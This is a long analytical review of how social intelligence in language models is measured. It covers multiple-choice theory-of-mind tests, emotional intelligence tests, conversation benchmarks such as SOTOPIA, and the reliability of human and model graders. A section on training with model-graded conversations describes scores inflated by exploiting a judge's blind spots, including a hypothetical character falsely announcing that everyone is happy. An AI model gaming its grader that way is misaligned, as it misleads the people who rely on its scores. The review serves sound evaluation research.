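Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, sampled 125 *Social IQa* questions and had people rate how plausible each answer was, from 1 to 5, without seeing the alternatives. For 22.4 per cent of the questions, the highest-rated answer was not the one in the answer key. In one of them, Ash has redeemed themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the question is how Ash will feel. Raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and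 "accomplished" 3.6. "Proud" is wrong according to the key, though most people in Ash's position would probably feel all three.

These disputed questions affect scores a lot. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 matched the key on 89.9 per cent of the undisputed questions and 53.8 per cent of the disputed ones, so more than half of its errors came from about a fifth of the test. People were also less accurate on the disputed questions, scoring 71.2 per cent compared with 94.4 per cent on the rest. Yi 9B, a much smaller model, scored 87.0 per cent overall and GPT-4 scored 81.7, a difference of about six questions. A very low score on *Social IQa* is still informative, because a model that expects Alex to run around in the mess is missing something basic. But differences between models that score above 80 per cent may mostly reflect how well each one predicts what a few crowd workers preferred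 in 2019.

### Keys that follow from the story

Theory-of-mind questions can have a firmer answer key, because the story itself can settle what a character believes, without a vote. In an invented example, Maya puts her sandwich in the office fridge and goes to a meeting. While she is away, Tom moves it to his desk drawer. If the question is where Maya will look for her sandwich, the answer is the fridge. Psychologists call this story, like the one about Sally and her ball, a false-belief task.

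But stories with this plot have been in print for decades, and language models learn from published text. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski used classic false-belief stories to test language models for theory of mind, and their good results started a debate. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, objected that trivial changes to the stories could make a model fail. According to *SocialMaze* (2025), later studies also found that success depended on quirks of the test items and the wording of the prompt.

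Suppose Maya reads a message from Tom saying that the sandwich is in his drawer. She will now look there. A model that has only learned how these stories usually go will still answer "the fridge". That mistake would make its correct answer to the original story poor evidence that it can track beliefs, though it wouldn't prove that it never can.

Testers have since started altering questions on purpose. *Social-R1* (2026) introduces ToMBench-Hard, a set of altered questions intended to defeat shortcuts such as picking the option that shares the most words with the question. The unaltered tests are also losing room to show improvement. ToMBench, a widely used collection of theory-of-mind questions, scores many abilities separately, and in *ZenGen* (2026), a report on measuring and training social intelligence, the best available model scored 90 per cent or more on just over half of them.

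A model that always correctly predicts where Maya will look may still not use that prediction to decide what to do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others will do *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them *functional* theory of mind. Tests for humans need only check for the literal kind, because someone who realises that their opponent always plays rock will play paper.

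The researchers had each model play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, and separately predict the opponent's next move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the points that the best possible play would have earned minus the points the model earned. Regret per round is 0 for perfect play and 1 for random play. Llama 2 70B Chat, a Meta model, predicted 92.1 per cent of the moves correctly. Its regret would have been 0.12 per round if it had acted on its predictions, but it was 0.86, not much better than random play. Mixtral, the best of the language models, predicted 96.7 per cent of the moves correctly and still had a regret of 0.54, while a simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.08.

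Those models date from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Some evidence suggests that the gap wasn't confined to weak models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment, published in 2025, with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but each prefers a different composer. When asked, GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but it didn't take turns when it played. *DialToM* (2026) builds the distinction into a benchmark, with some tasks on interpreting a past dialogue and others on forecasting how it will continue. A question about beliefs with a fixed answer tests only the literal half of the distinction, however carefully its author has guarded against memorised stories.

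### Tests written for people

Psychologists already had tests of emotional and social skill for humans, some long in use, and giving them to a chatbot takes little more than pasting in the questions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models scored 81 per cent on average, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies.

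| Test | Task | Source of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Choose the emotion a situation would cause, or the event behind an emotion | A theory of how people's appraisals of events produce emotions | 78% | 60% |
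| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Typical signs of each emotion, from theory and earlier data | 85% | 67% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Regulation) | Choose what you would think when upset at work | A list of helpful and unhelpful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Management) | Choose what you would do about somebody else's emotion at work | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% |

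One of the regulation items shows how a theoretical key works. You have finished an important project, and you are irritated because your boss complains that you neglected the others. Thinking that bosses are never fully satisfied earns credit, because acceptance is on the list of helpful strategies. You get no credit for thinking that your boss is always unfair and that you should consider quitting, because that blames someone else. This is decent general advice, but some bosses are unfair, and an employee who has noticed this may be more perceptive than one who gives the credited answer. The score measures knowledge of which thoughts psychologists class as helpful. A language model can learn this from the large amount of psychology in its training data.

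The models probably hadn't just memorised the answers, although the full item lists for three of the tests are online. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, with answer keys. The new versions were about as hard as the originals for 467 human participants (63 per cent correct against 62), and people's scores on the two versions correlated at .46. Raters found that only 12 per cent of the new scenarios closely resembled an old one. ChatGPT-4 had evidently learned the principles behind the answer keys, which is real knowledge about emotions, or at least about how psychologists describe them.

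The 25-point lead over humans is harder to interpret. The gap is 18 points on the two tests about identifying emotions and their causes, and between 26 and 30 on the three about choosing an action or a thought. In the two Geneva workplace tests, people say what they themselves would think or do, so someone who knows the recommended answer but honestly reports that they would sulk loses marks. A chatbot has no such past behavior to report. The human scores also came from earlier studies, mostly of students, rather than from people tested alongside the models.

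*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) dealt with the memorisation problem by using a test whose answer key had never been published. The test describes twelve awkward situations at work, such as a heated but factual argument with a team member about how to do a shared task. For each one, the test-taker chooses the best and the worst of four actions. To create the key, 109 consultants in team development rated how effective each action would be. Test-takers gain a point for each choice that matches the key and lose a point each time they choose the best action as the worst or the worst as the best, so scores run from −24 to 24.

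Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten runs, Microsoft Copilot 17.5, the assistant at You.com 16.8, ChatGPT 14.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 13.9. The 276 humans averaged 14.2. They were young, well-educated applicants for pilot training who took the test as part of the selection, so they had good reason to try hard. This makes the higher scores of four of the chatbots more impressive than they would be against a casual sample, at least as a measure of agreement with consultants.

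The chatbots seem to have shared an approach. In one situation, 59 per cent of the applicants chose the action the consultants considered best, but no chatbot chose it in any of its ten runs. When the chatbots rated every action for effectiveness, their ratings correlated between .81 and .98 with one another, and between .78 and .87 with those of the consultants. Because the five chatbots learned from much of the same text, their judgments are not independent. Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that the consultants were Western, and that recommending a competent action does not guarantee behaving competently.

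### Ranking the bad answers too

A model that only has to choose the best response can do well without knowing which of the others would cause real offence. In NICE, published in May 2026, Qi and colleagues therefore have the model rank three responses. One is the best available, one is partly reasonable, and one ignores something important or oversteps a boundary. The model gets credit only if the whole ranking is correct. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so guessing would score about 0.17. A model that always recognised the best response and guessed the order of the other two would score 0.50.

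The benchmark has 137 such items, written in Chinese and set in Chinese contexts. They fall under four categories (cognition, interaction, experience and norms), which divide into 11 dimensions and then into 34 facets, such as staying consistent over several turns of a conversation. Each item belongs to one facet. On 29 April 2026 the researchers ran five models three times each. They also tested 14 university-educated native Chinese speakers.

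| | All items | Communication items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.788 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.786 | 0.361 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.747 | 0.444 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.725 | 0.444 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.711 | 0.500 |
| Average of the models | 0.751 | 0.428 |
| Average of the people | 0.704 | 0.518 |

Whether the models' lead means better social intelligence depends on the answer key. Two researchers with backgrounds in psychology wrote the items, including the correct order of the answers, and twelve evaluators checked them over several rounds. The lead therefore means that the models agreed with these experts slightly more often than 14 educated adults did. It was largest on social responsibility (0.900 against 0.726), which covers protecting confidential information and explaining how an AI system reached its decision, both of which developers train chatbots to do. The human participants'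 scores therefore depended partly on how well they knew the duties of an AI.

The statistics also overstate how firm the lead is. Qi and colleagues report p < .001, meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if models and people were equal. But they counted 15 runs as 15 separate models, when they had tested five models three times each. The settings made each model's answers as repeatable as possible, so three runs are hardly more informative than one. If each model counts once, the same calculation gives a p between .03 and .04. The lead may well be real for these 137 items, but the evidence for it is modest.

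Communication is the only dimension on which people clearly did better than the models, by 9.0 points, and all five models had their lowest score there. The researchers illustrate the weakness with an item about a first meeting. Models and people agreed on the best of the three responses but differed on "bowing at 180 degrees", which ten of the 14 people ranked last. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second in every run, and GPT-5.5 explained afterwards that the bow expressed politeness. Qi and colleagues conclude that models can overvalue deference and fail to notice when it becomes absurd. The example is a good argument for asking for a full ranking, because a test that asked only for the best response would have missed the difference. It's less clear that the mistake is a social one, because a model may have read the phrase as "a very deep bow" without working out that bending 180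 degrees would put the head by the shins.

That one item seems to make up the entire nonverbal communication facet. Ten of 14 people (71.4 per cent) answered it correctly. Qwen and Gemini were right in every run and Claude and GPT-5.5 in none, so if DeepSeek was right in one of its three runs, the models were right 7 times out of 15, or 46.7 per cent. The difference of 24.8 points matches the gap the researchers report for the facet. They call this gap exploratory because the facet has so few items.

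They are more confident about multi-turn communication, where the models trail people by 52.4 points. But there are only 12 communication items for six facets, an average of two each. If multi-turn communication has two, those two items account for 8.7 of the 9.0 points by which the models trail people on communication overall. Claude answered all the items in this facet correctly and Qwen answered none correctly, which doesn't fit a weakness common to all language models.

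People also found communication hardest, and the evaluators gave its items the lowest average mark of any dimension for reliability, which included clear wording and an accurate key. Some of the disputed orders may be debatable. The researchers answer that the failures are systematic, since in 78.3 per cent of cases a model got a communication item right in all three runs or wrong in all three. But a model on repeatable settings will also give the same answer three times to a badly written question. NICE makes a reasonable case that current models know the conventions of Chinese social life about as well as educated adults do. It needs many more questions per facet to diagnose what the models lack.

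### Questions chosen because models fail them

SoMBench, the July 2026 benchmark in *ZenGen*, has far more questions, with 3,481 built on 284 scenarios. The developers divide social intelligence into reasoning about minds, handling interactions and weighing norms, and then into 17 narrower dimensions and 71 kinds of task. Each scenario has up to four kinds of question: multiple choice with one right answer, multiple choice with several, a claim for the model to judge, and an open-ended question marked by two automated judges. Because the scenario stays the same, a difference in scores between formats should reflect the format.

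The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 72.08 per cent, and the worst, a small Qwen model, scored 42.69. No model reached 90 per cent on any of the 17 dimensions. These low scores, which the developers take as a sign that language models have a long way to go, are partly a result of how they chose the questions. After writing the original questions, they generated harder variants, tried them on several models and preferred the ones that the models got wrong. These variants make up about half of the benchmark. Choosing questions this way is sensible for ranking strong models, but it makes the scores a poor measure of models' social ability in general.

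Fifteen reviewers with psychology backgrounds answered the questions without seeing the answer key, to catch faulty questions, but *ZenGen* gives no human score to compare with the models' scores. If ordinary people also scored 72 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 would be doing as well as we could reasonably expect.

On average, the models got 94.5 per cent of the single-answer questions right, but only 55.6 per cent of those with several right options. The developers think that models tend to detect one social cue and lose track of the rest. But some of the drop must come from the scoring, which requires a model to select every right option and no wrong one. If a model judged each of four options correctly 86.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole question right only 56 per cent of the time (0.865⁴).

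The averages by format also don't fit the rest of the results. Weighted by the number of questions, they imply that the typical model scored about 69 per cent overall, but only three of the 20 models scored above 69. The averages for short and long scenarios imply 59 per cent, which fits the ranking better. *ZenGen* doesn't explain the discrepancy. Single-answer questions are probably still by far the easiest, but the exact figures are unreliable.

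### A key made of facts

All these tests have the old drawback of putting the social situation into words. Some newer benchmarks use recordings instead. *SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2026) has 5,455 questions about 2,792 video clips. Leading models tested on it were relatively good at understanding what was happening in a scene, but weak at inferring people's mental states and relationships and at predicting what they would do next.

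*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses recordings. The task is to judge whether two people in a 20-second conversation already knew each other or were strangers. The true answer is known for each recording, so the key needs neither experts nor a vote. Every pair plays the same icebreaker game, discussing questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic doesn't reveal the answer and the evidence has to come from timing, tone, laughter and movement. Half of the 96 clips are of strangers. The researchers tested 26 models, each working from a transcript, from sound, or from video with sound, and had about 90 people rate clips in each form.

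Neither the models nor the human raters could do it from the transcript. With sound, the best model was right 66.7 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 63.5 per cent of the time. With video, the best model again scored 66.7 and the human vote 71.9, while a single person averaged 60.9. None of the gaps between the best model and the human vote was statistically reliable, and Girard and colleagues describe the models as matching the human vote. With 96 clips, however, a five-point gap is five clips, so the study could easily miss a real difference. Each top score is also the best from several models, twelve with sound and five with video. Only three results in the study, all from Google models, were clearly better than guessing.

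Despite the similar scores, the model and the human vote made different errors. On video, the best model correctly identified 91.7 per cent of the pairs who didn't know each other but only 41.7 per cent of the pairs who did. The human vote was right about 74.5 per cent of the strangers and 70.2 per cent of the pairs who knew each other. The model's answer was "strangers" unless the evidence was strong, while people gave both answers about equally often.

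Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems of this kind, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Let H be the share of acquainted pairs that a rater calls "familiar", and F the share of strangers that the rater wrongly calls "familiar". The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

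d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A c of 0 means no leaning towards either answer, and a positive c here means a leaning towards "strangers". The best video model could tell acquaintances from strangers about as well as the crowd could, with a d′ of 1.12 against the crowd's 1.16. But its c was 0.77, compared with 0.06 for the crowd. The model lost accuracy because it answered "strangers" too often for a test with equal numbers of each.

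A leaning like this can also make a model look more capable than it is. Girard and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Strachan and others gave theory-of-mind questions to models and 1,907 people, and traced one apparent model advantage to a preference for a certain kind of answer. On *FriendBench*, models lean in different directions, and one audio model called every pair familiar, so a reasonable assumption that most pairs of people are strangers doesn't explain the leaning.

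In use, the model's leaning towards judging people to be strangers could matter more than its overall accuracy. A monitoring system in a care home, for example, might have to tell whether a visitor knows the resident. If nine visitors in ten do, then at the rates measured on video the model would be right about 47 per cent of the time (0.9 × 41.7 + 0.1 × 91.7) and the human crowd about 71 per cent. At a conference where nine pairs in ten have just met, the model would be right 87 per cent of the time and the crowd 74 per cent.

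## What do graded conversations measure?

Graded conversations test whether a model can talk to the people involved in a situation such as a quarrel, rather than just answer fixed questions about it. The tester writes a scenario and gives each participant a role, and often a goal hidden from the other side. The model then talks for several turns with a person or another model. In shorter versions, it writes a single reply to a conversation that has already started. People or a model judge then grade the result.

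In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The model playing the seller has a private goal of getting $90, and the model playing the buyer wants to pay $80. The two models could reasonably haggle in many ways, so the tester cannot write an answer key. The meaning of the score depends on what the graders were told to look for and how well they judge it.

### Seven scales

The chair example comes from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark on which many later ones build. It combines 90 scenarios with 40 characters to make 450 tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, invented the characters, including their values, jobs and secrets, and drafted the scenarios, which the researchers checked by hand. Characters who are strangers see nothing of each other's profiles, while friends see everything except the secrets. On each turn a character can speak, gesture,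 act physically, stay silent or leave. The conversation ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns.

A grader then scores each character on seven scales. The table gives GPT-4's average scores as a player, with GPT-4 also acting as the judge. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's scores for models and the scores human raters gave them.

| Scale | Range | What the grader asks | GPT-4's score | Judge and people |
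|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Did the character get what they wanted? | 7.62 | .71 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Did they act naturally and in character? | 9.28 | .45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did they learn anything new and important? | 3.73 | .33 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Did the relationship get better or worse? | 1.94 | .56 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Did they gain or lose? | 0.81 | .62 |
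| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did they give away something private? | −0.14 | .22 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did they break a norm or a law? | −0.07 | .33 |

The last two scales have no positive scores because the researchers regard keeping secrets and following rules as the minimum to expect. A character who behaves properly gets 0, and one who breaks a rule gets a penalty. But the overall score is the plain average of all seven scales, so a gain on another scale can cancel the penalty.

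In practice the penalty hardly affected the results. The four models in the study averaged between −0.07 and −0.11 for social rules. Zhou and colleagues take the negative averages as a sign that all the models risk violating norms, but on a scale with a maximum of 0, one breach in a hundred conversations makes the average negative. The judge, GPT-4, may also have missed some breaches, since it often gave higher marks than people did on secrets and social rules.

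To check GPT-4's ratings, the researchers had crowd workers rate 200 conversations on the same scales. The workers agreed with one another moderately well, at .50 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their average ratings correlated .71 with GPT-4's for goal completion, so the two sets of ratings shared about half their variation. For social rules the correlation was .33, or about 11 per cent shared variation. GPT-4 was therefore a fair substitute for human raters in judging whether a character achieved its goal, but a poor one in judging whether the character followed social rules.

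People also took part in the conversations, on 20 tasks that were especially hard for GPT-4. When the two talked with each other, people scored 5.95 for goal completion and GPT-4 scored 4.85. People were better at haggling. With a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454, which left it no room to bargain without going over its target, while people started at $400. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn to people's 16.8, and usually repeated what the other person had said before answering. Because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 found especially hard, the gap probably overstates people's general advantage. The averages across all seven scales are much closer, at 2.68 for people and 2.59 for GPT-4, partly because people lost 0.60 points for breaking social rules and GPT-4 lost none.

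A conversation score also depends on the partner. In one task, two characters must find out whether they have a mutual friend. GPT-4 failed it when its partner, Meta's Llama 2, kept ignoring the question, even after GPT-4 politely pointed this out. Giving every model the same partner makes the scores easier to compare, but they measure only how well each model does with that partner.

### Training on the grade

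Once a program can grade conversations cheaply, developers can use the grades for training. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tried this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote new tasks, played both characters and graded the conversations for goal completion. The researchers trained the small model on GPT-4's highest-graded conversations, then on its own highest-graded ones. Both GPT-4 and people then graded the trained model on hard SOTOPIA tasks.

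The GPT-4 judge scored the small trained model almost as high as GPT-4 itself on goal completion, at 5.71 against 5.89. Human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25, a gap of 0.96 rather than 0.18. The judge's scores were higher than the human ones by 1.42 points for the small model and 0.64 for GPT-4.

This is expected when conversations are selected by an imperfect grade. A conversation can get a 9 because the character did well or because it contains something the judge scores too highly, such as, in a hypothetical case, the character cheerfully announcing that everyone is happy with the deal. Training on the 9s teaches the model both. With more training, more of the model's score may come from things the judge scores too highly.

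The judge correctly scored the trained model as better than the untrained one, but got the size of the improvement wrong. On the hard tasks, people rated the trained model 2.05 points higher for believability, 1.91 higher for relationship and 1.11 higher for social rules, even though the researchers had selected the training conversations only for goal completion.

Later studies dealt with this problem in different ways. *SDPO* (2025) concentrates on the goal and relationship scales because GPT-4o's ratings are close to people's on those two. That is sensible for accuracy, but it gives less attention to the scale for social rules, and a liar who stays on good terms with his victim does well on the other two. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) repeated its evaluation with Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. Llama tended to give higher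 scores and distinguished less well between good and bad conversations, so a 7.5 from one judge can't be compared with a 7.5 from another. Nobody had checked either judge's ratings against people's on SOTOPIA.

*One Model, All Roles* (2026) went back to all seven scales and used GPT-5 to grade the conversations in both the training setup and the tests. GPT-5 is far better at reading comprehension than GPT-4 was in 2023, and may be less likely to give empty phrases high scores. But the same arrangement produced the inflated scores in 2024, and only new human ratings could show whether scores are still inflated.

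The conversation partner can cause a similar problem. *EIBench* (2026) tests how well a model manages a simulated person's emotions in four kinds of scene, which it calls support, defence, repair and charm. It uses the same simulator for training and evaluation, so a model could become very good at calming the simulator without getting much better at calming people. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) warns that characters written by a language model tend to be alike and to carry that model's biases. It checks its results by replacing the main judge with a model from another family. If the ranking stays the same, it is less likely to reflect one judge's preferences, although judges trained on much the same text may share some preferences.

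### Good analysis and worse replies

When a conversation goes badly, a single grade doesn't show whether the model misread the other person or understood them but said the wrong thing. SocialEval, the 2025 benchmark of branching stories, therefore scores the outcome separately from the skills used to reach it. For both scores, the model chooses from prewritten options, which avoids the problems with graders but means it never has to write its own responses.

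*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) makes a similar distinction with real conversations. It uses 2,221 dialogues from a Chinese social networking app, where people were mostly trying to get to know each other better. Each dialogue ends with a message that is hard to answer, such as a hint, a sarcastic remark, a rejection, or a question meant to test how serious the other person is. The model writes two replies on the user's behalf. Before the first, it writes an analysis of the other person's motive, what caused the remark, their emotional attitude, and its own aim and strategy. It writes the second without any analysis, so that the researchers can compare the two.

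Three graduate students graded eight models on 312 of the dialogues, giving a score of 0, 5 or 10 each time. They agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .712 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A fourth graduate student, with a background in psychology, did the same task as the models and served as the human expert.

| | Analysis of the other person's motive | Reply after analysis | Direct reply |
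|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.04 | 5.73 | 5.94 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 7.62 | 5.32 | 5.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 5.07 | 4.54 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 2.63 | 4.63 | 5.00 |
| Human expert | 5.68 | 6.13 | 6.40 |

Gemini scored 8.04 for analysis and 5.94 for replies, but these scores don't show that it is worse at replying. An analysis earns 10 for accuracy and deep insight, a reply earns 10 on different criteria, and nobody knows whether the two are equally hard. The comparison with the human expert is more informative, because the same graders scored the expert well below the best models for analysis but above every model for replies.

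Even so, the expert was one student, and another might have written worse replies or better analyses. The models' analyses were longer and more detailed, which helps when graders are looking for depth. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert answered from intuition, and that having to spell out the steps made the replies stiffer. This is plausible, and it means the analysis score partly measures willingness to write at length about a text message. The results for Doubao 1.5 Pro Character also support this, since it wrote by far the worst analyses of the eight models but better direct replies than GPT-4o.

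The marks for replies also depend on a particular idea of social skill. An adequate reply that "tends toward passive defense" gets 5, while a reply must take control of the conversation to get 10. Huang and colleagues draw on a theory in which people also negotiate power with every message. But someone who has just turned down a date may prefer a reply that gracefully accepts the refusal over one that takes control.

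The study also compared each model's two replies with each other. Averaged over the eight models, the direct reply won about 63 per cent of the time, which suggests that writing an analysis first makes replies worse. On the scale from 0 to 10, however, the two kinds of reply averaged almost the same (5.09 for direct replies and 5.04 for those written after an analysis). For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, the replies written after an analysis had the higher average, 4.85 against 4.47, but won only 39 per cent of the comparisons. The two methods probably gave different results because the scale has just three levels. When both replies got a 5, the graders still had to choose one, so a slight preference counted as a win in the comparison but didn't affect the average.

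AttuneBench provides more evidence that a model can understand a conversation well but reply poorly. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from 200 real conversations, and they object to benchmarks in which outsiders label the emotions of someone they never talked to. According to the AttuneBench website, a Qwen model did best on the measures that cover a whole conversation, but its draft replies scored lowest, 9 points below the next-lowest model's. A model judge graded the drafts, so the gap could partly reflect that judge's preferences.

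### Choosing between two replies

Many benchmarks use pairwise comparison instead of marks out of ten. A judge sees two responses and chooses the better one. The largest human study of this kind on social intelligence is *Social Arena*, the source of the café scene with Alex and Jamie. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 recruiting and training raters, who cast 17,676 votes on 5,702 scenes. The study compared fifteen models, testing each pair in 50 to 80 scenes.

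For each scene, two anonymous models write the character's thoughts, sorted by type (emotions, beliefs, intentions and so on), and then what the character says or does. At least three raters then choose one of four labels: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are poor. The majority decides, and the researchers discard a scene if three raters give three different labels.

They turn the results into Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each model gets one number, R, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one model will beat the other:

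P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win 1/(1 + 0.56) of the comparisons, or 64 per cent. With equal ratings each wins half, and with a 400-point gap the higher-rated model wins 91 per cent. A program searches for the ratings that best fit all the results.

Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,400 doesn't show that a model is good at anything. A 100-point gap can separate two models that both upset Jamie or two that both comfort him. The raters' labels "both good" and "both poor" record which is the case, but a standard Elo calculation counts either one as a draw.

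A model with a win rate of 64 per cent might be slightly better in every scene, or clearly better in 28 per cent of scenes and indistinguishable in the rest (0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64). In the second case, someone choosing a model to handle angry customers would need to know which scenes make up the 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the models changed with the type of scene, for example between conflicts and friendships.

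Unreliable raters shrink the gaps between models' scores. If one model writes the better reply in every scene, but raters recognise this only 70 per cent of the time, the formula gives that model a lead of just 147 points. More careful raters would widen the lead, so a 100-point gap on one benchmark can't be compared with a 100-point gap on another.

The top three models on *Social Arena* were GPT-5.1 (November 2025 version), Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8, with similar ratings. Small open models came last. Each model appeared in about 760 scenes. By a rough calculation, that leaves a margin of error of about 25 points either way, so the order of models as close as the top three may be due to chance. The researchers infer from the ranking that social intelligence is largely independent of problem-solving, but a ranking alone can't establish that.

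The researchers' main conclusion about the models is that they understand better than they act. It rests on the comments raters had to write with their votes. The researchers used a language model to split these comments into 51,203 separate judgements, which they grouped by theme. Six of the ten most common themes were about behaviour, such as repairing a relationship or calming a conflict, and most comments on these six were negative.

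But how often people complain about something is a poor measure of how bad it is, since they may complain more about the things that matter more to them. The instructions also directed the raters' attention towards behaviour, because a correct insight into somebody's mind counted in a model's favour only if it led the character to act better. SI-Bench supports the same conclusion more strongly, because its graders marked analyses and replies separately and could compare the models with a person.

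EQ-Bench, a leaderboard for emotional intelligence by Samuel Paech, produces Elo ratings without human votes. Its third version, from 2025, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. According to a guide to EQ-Bench, models take part in multi-turn dialogues or answer analysis questions. The judge compares two models' responses to the same prompts on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity, and whether the response supports or challenges the person as the scene requires. The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the comparisons at once and predicts wins in the same way as the formula above.

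The EQ-Bench leaderboard also has columns for qualities such as safety, warmth, compliance and moralising, but these don't affect the rating. A model could moralise more than its predecessor and still rank higher if the judge preferred its responses on the eight criteria. The rating is best read as how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet would prefer one model's responses to another's.

### How reliable are the graders?

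Human raters are the usual standard for checking a model judge, but they often disagree. On *Social Arena*, all three raters gave the same label in 39 per cent of scenes, two agreed in 53 per cent, and all three differed in 8 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this highly consistent, because three people choosing at random among four labels would all agree only 6 per cent of the time.

That comparison is too generous. The raters seldom called a tie, and 83 per cent of their votes were for A or B. Three people guessing with that mix of labels would all agree about 14 per cent of the time. It is also possible to work out the agreement between any two raters. They gave the same label in about 57 per cent of cases, and guessing would produce about 36 per cent. The standard correction for chance is

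κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.57 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or roughly .32. Raters do see something in common, but much less than the majority verdicts suggest, because a two-to-one vote counts as a plain win.

The figure is almost the same for a different kind of conversation. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional scriptwriters on everyday matters such as fixing a printer or choosing a phone. At each turn, the researchers hid the scriptwriter's next line and had a model write one. Five people then compared the two lines for content and style, and judged whether the model's line continued the conversation reasonably. All five agreed in about a quarter of cases, and the average κ was .33.

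Model judges did best where people agreed. A judge scoring from 1 to 5 matched the raters' most common answer 63 per cent of the time when all five raters agreed, 38 per cent when three or four did, and 34 per cent when only two did. A judge that answered only yes or no matched it 93, 80 and about 76 per cent of the time, partly because it had only two answers to choose from. Some of the judges' apparent errors therefore came in cases where people also disagreed. Human disagreement doesn't explain all of the errors, though, because where three or four raters agreed, human raters matched the most common answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the five-point judge.

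UPHELD also found that its best judge prompt correlated only .40 with people's ratings of content, while a simple measure of how similar two texts are in meaning reached .58. This is weaker evidence against model judges than it seems. The raters scored how close each line came to the scriptwriter's, and the similarity measure had that line to compare with but the judges did not, so the judges were partly rating something different. UPHELD also doesn't test social skill as such, because a reply about printer settings can be consistent and reasonable without showing any.

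*Social Arena* provides a more direct test. Three experts labelled 152 of its comparisons, and the researchers checked how often human raters and four models gave the same label. The human raters matched the experts 84 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max matched them between 43 and 45 per cent of the time. Guessing at random among the four labels would score 25 per cent. However, about 44 per cent of all votes on *Social Arena* were for B, so if the 152 cases have a similar mix, a judge that always answered "B" would have done about as well as the four models.

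Some of the gap may come from ties. When the experts thought both replies were good, a judge that preferred one was marked wrong, just as it was for preferring the reply the experts thought worse. For a ranking, picking a winner in a tie is less of a problem than picking the wrong winner. The human score of 84 per cent is surprisingly high, given that two raters in the main study agreed only 57 per cent of the time. The experts' cases may have been clearer than most, which would make the judges' scores look even worse, because UPHELD's judges did best on clear cases. The judges' explanations were even further off than their labels, matching the experts' reasons in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for people.

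There is still a good case for model judges. A human vote in *Social Arena* cost about $7.50, and a developer who wants to compare fifty versions of a model every week can't pay for thousands of votes each time. A model judge can apply the same instructions to every conversation without getting tired, and other researchers can rerun it. It can also rank models correctly even if it is poor at judging individual cases. If a judge picks the better reply only 60 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are random, the better model will almost certainly come out ahead over several hundred comparisons. In the original SOTOPIA study, human ratings and GPT-4's ratings showed similar trends across the models.

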